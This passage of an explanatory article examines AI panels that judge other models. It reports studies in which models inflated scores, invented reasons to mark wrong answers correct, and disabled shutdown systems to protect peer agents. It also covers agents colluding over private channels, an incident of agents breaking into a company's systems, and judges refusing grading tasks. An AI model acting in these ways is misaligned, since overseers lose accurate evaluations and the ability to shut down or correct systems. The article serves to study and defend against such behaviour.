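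Even without the six views, the four small open models that rated all the answers agreed poorly, scoring 0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Low agreement leaves less room for shared error, but these judges were not very accurate either. They gave correct answers an average rating of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, compared with 4.90 and 1.60 when they could see the benchmark's correct answer. A panel of weak judges therefore needs trusted answers even if its members err independently.

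### Scores that decide whether another model survives

A judge might also raise a model's score to protect that model from the consequences of a low one. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It reports that all eight acted to protect other models in some way without being told to. Inflating scores was one of several ways they did this.

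In *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, a fictional company asks a model to score 20 answers from another AI agent. According to its policy document, the company will shut down any agent whose average score is below a threshold, such as 80%. The answers deserve a lower average, so an honest judge would trigger the shutdown. In another version, the model grades an agent's financial results from A to C, and a C means shutdown.

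The model also reads a memory file about 47 rounds of games with the other agent. The file gives that agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, depending on the version.

Models sometimes give passing scores by mistake or out of ordinary leniency. The researchers therefore ran a version with no shutdown policy and measured

$$\text{score inflation} = \text{share of passing scores with the policy} - \text{share without it}$$

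For example, if a model passed the agent in 45 of 100 runs with the policy and 15 of 100 without it, inflation would be 30 percentage points. The researchers also compared runs where the company told the judge that people would review its decisions with runs where the company said nobody would.

Potter and colleagues report rates of protective behaviour of up to 99% for cooperative agents. This figure covers several kinds of behaviour, including disabling the shutdown system, so it is not a rate of score inflation.

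The rates for particular models may not last, either. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same general pattern. Its rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, they also got results that differed from the published ones. Google may have updated the model in the meantime.

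Some models, especially the two from Anthropic, sometimes refused the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. Refusing is more honest than inflating a score, but it leaves the organiser without a rating. If a panel's strictest judges refused most often, the remaining scores would be too high.

### Favouritism or a response to the scenario

Models sometimes inflated scores on purpose. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes reasoning that models wrote after researchers told them nobody would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting the other agent, and Gemini 3 Pro made up technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. These notes show that the models noticed the conflict, but not whether they were loyal to other AI models.

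*Peer Preservation in LLMs* tested for such loyalty by replacing the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection for people and for AI agents did not differ significantly. Reluctance to cause serious harm with a low score could explain this better than loyalty among AIs, just as a teacher might be tempted to round up a mark if a fail meant expulsion.

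The test could have missed a modest preference for AI agents. With 50 runs in each condition, the margin of error for the difference between two rates near 50% is about 20 percentage points.

Models protected cooperative agents more than uncooperative ones, which looks more like reciprocity. However, the cooperative agents had been generous in games, not in ratings, and could not rate the judge in return. The scenario also draws attention to the trust score. The judge is told to read its memory, which contains little except a glowing report on the agent it has to grade, so it might reasonably treat the report as something it is meant to use.

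The follow-up study varies these cues in separate versions, which replace the games with a record of conversations about weather, travel, languages and astronomy, change the other agent's model family, or add an explicit request to grade objectively. If scores rose just as much after these conversations, the trust score could not be the main cause. If they rose only for agents from the judge's own family, favouritism would become more plausible.

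Without settling this question, a developer can leave out of a judge's instructions what will happen to the model being scored and how that model has treated the judge, since judges seldom need to know either. Hiding only the model's name would not be enough, because a judge that wanted to avoid causing any shutdown would still know that a low score would cause one.

### What agents do with a private channel

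To act as a ring, AI judges would need to coordinate. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI agents would coordinate if they could talk privately. The agents worked together on tasks such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings and moving hospital supplies, but they did not rate anything.

In the main test, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a channel that the others could not read. The agents' instructions did not mention collusion. For 19 models, the researchers compared ten runs with the channel and ten without it on two measures. An AI judge scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The researchers also calculated how much better the pair's choices served the pair's interests than the other agents' choices served their own.

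With the channel, the collusion score for messages rose by 0.51 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage over the others rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the change could easily have been due to chance. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, close to the nine or ten expected if the channel had no effect.

Even the rise in collusive messages may overstate the danger. In one example, an agent privately tells another which job it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. Sensible colleagues would do the same, although they should tell the rest of the team.

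Nakamura and colleagues ran 50 comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini and found a significant increase in the pair's advantage. But they had chosen this model because it showed a large increase in the first ten comparisons, so the result needs repeating with fresh runs.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained some advantage. In the hospital task, colluding agents were most successful when one of them controlled the shared supplies. The equivalent role on a panel of judges would be that of a model that combines the others' scores into a verdict. A developer can remove that risk by combining the scores with a fixed formula.

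The experiment suggests that AI agents seldom collude effectively just because they have a private channel, but that they can if someone instructs them to. It does not show what effect training might have. If a developer rewarded judges for agreeing with one another, the judges could learn to coordinate without being told to.

### Whether separating the judges helps

So far, the evidence that AI judges share errors is stronger than the evidence that they collude. A remedy for AI panels should therefore be assessed partly by how much it reduces $r$.

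Of the usual remedies, only choosing judges from different families aims to reduce $r$ directly. Suppose two judges from the same developer have an error correlation of 0.7, and two from different developers 0.3. Nine judges from three developers would then be worth about 2.1 independent judges. Keeping one judge from each developer would still give about 1.9, with a third as many judges to run. Nine judges from nine developers would be worth about 2.6.

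Variety among judges helps in this example, but the gain is limited because models from different developers still share errors. Agents-as-Peers used models from nine developers, yet its eleven judges per answer seem to have been equivalent to only about two independent judges. Mixing families also would not remove the effects of seeing others' views. When Guerra and colleagues left out all ratings of answers from a judge's own family, every judge's ratings still shifted in the same direction as before. Using different families is more useful against favouritism, since it lets the organiser bar judges from scoring models from their own family.

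Hiding identities prevents judges from relying on a model's reputation, but most models in Agents-as-Peers still preferred their own answers when names were hidden. An organiser could have another model rephrase every answer to disguise its style, but that could introduce mistakes, and the rephrased answers might appeal most to the model that rewrote them. Excluding self-ratings is simpler. Neither step affects $r$ if the judges all like the same kind of wrong answer.

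Keeping judges from communicating prevents them from making pacts or influencing one another, and it has almost no downside because judges can score answers without talking. But it does not remove the errors they already share.

Judges that can use software tools may also find unplanned ways to communicate. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents built a message board while breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An organiser can avoid this by giving judges only the question and the answers. If agents must communicate to do their work, the organiser can monitor them. Nakamura and colleagues found that checking private messages and verifying agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion.

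An organiser can measure how much a panel's errors overlap by planting answers with known faults and recording which judges miss which faults. Suppose two judges each miss 40 of 200 planted faults. If their errors were independent, they would have about eight misses in common. If they have 24 in common, the correlation $r$ between their errors is 0.5.

The test is only as good as the planted faults, which should resemble the mistakes models really make. If they do, the organiser can use the results to choose judges. A judge that misses 50 faults, few of which the other judges also miss, may improve the panel more than one that misses 40, nearly all of which the others miss too.
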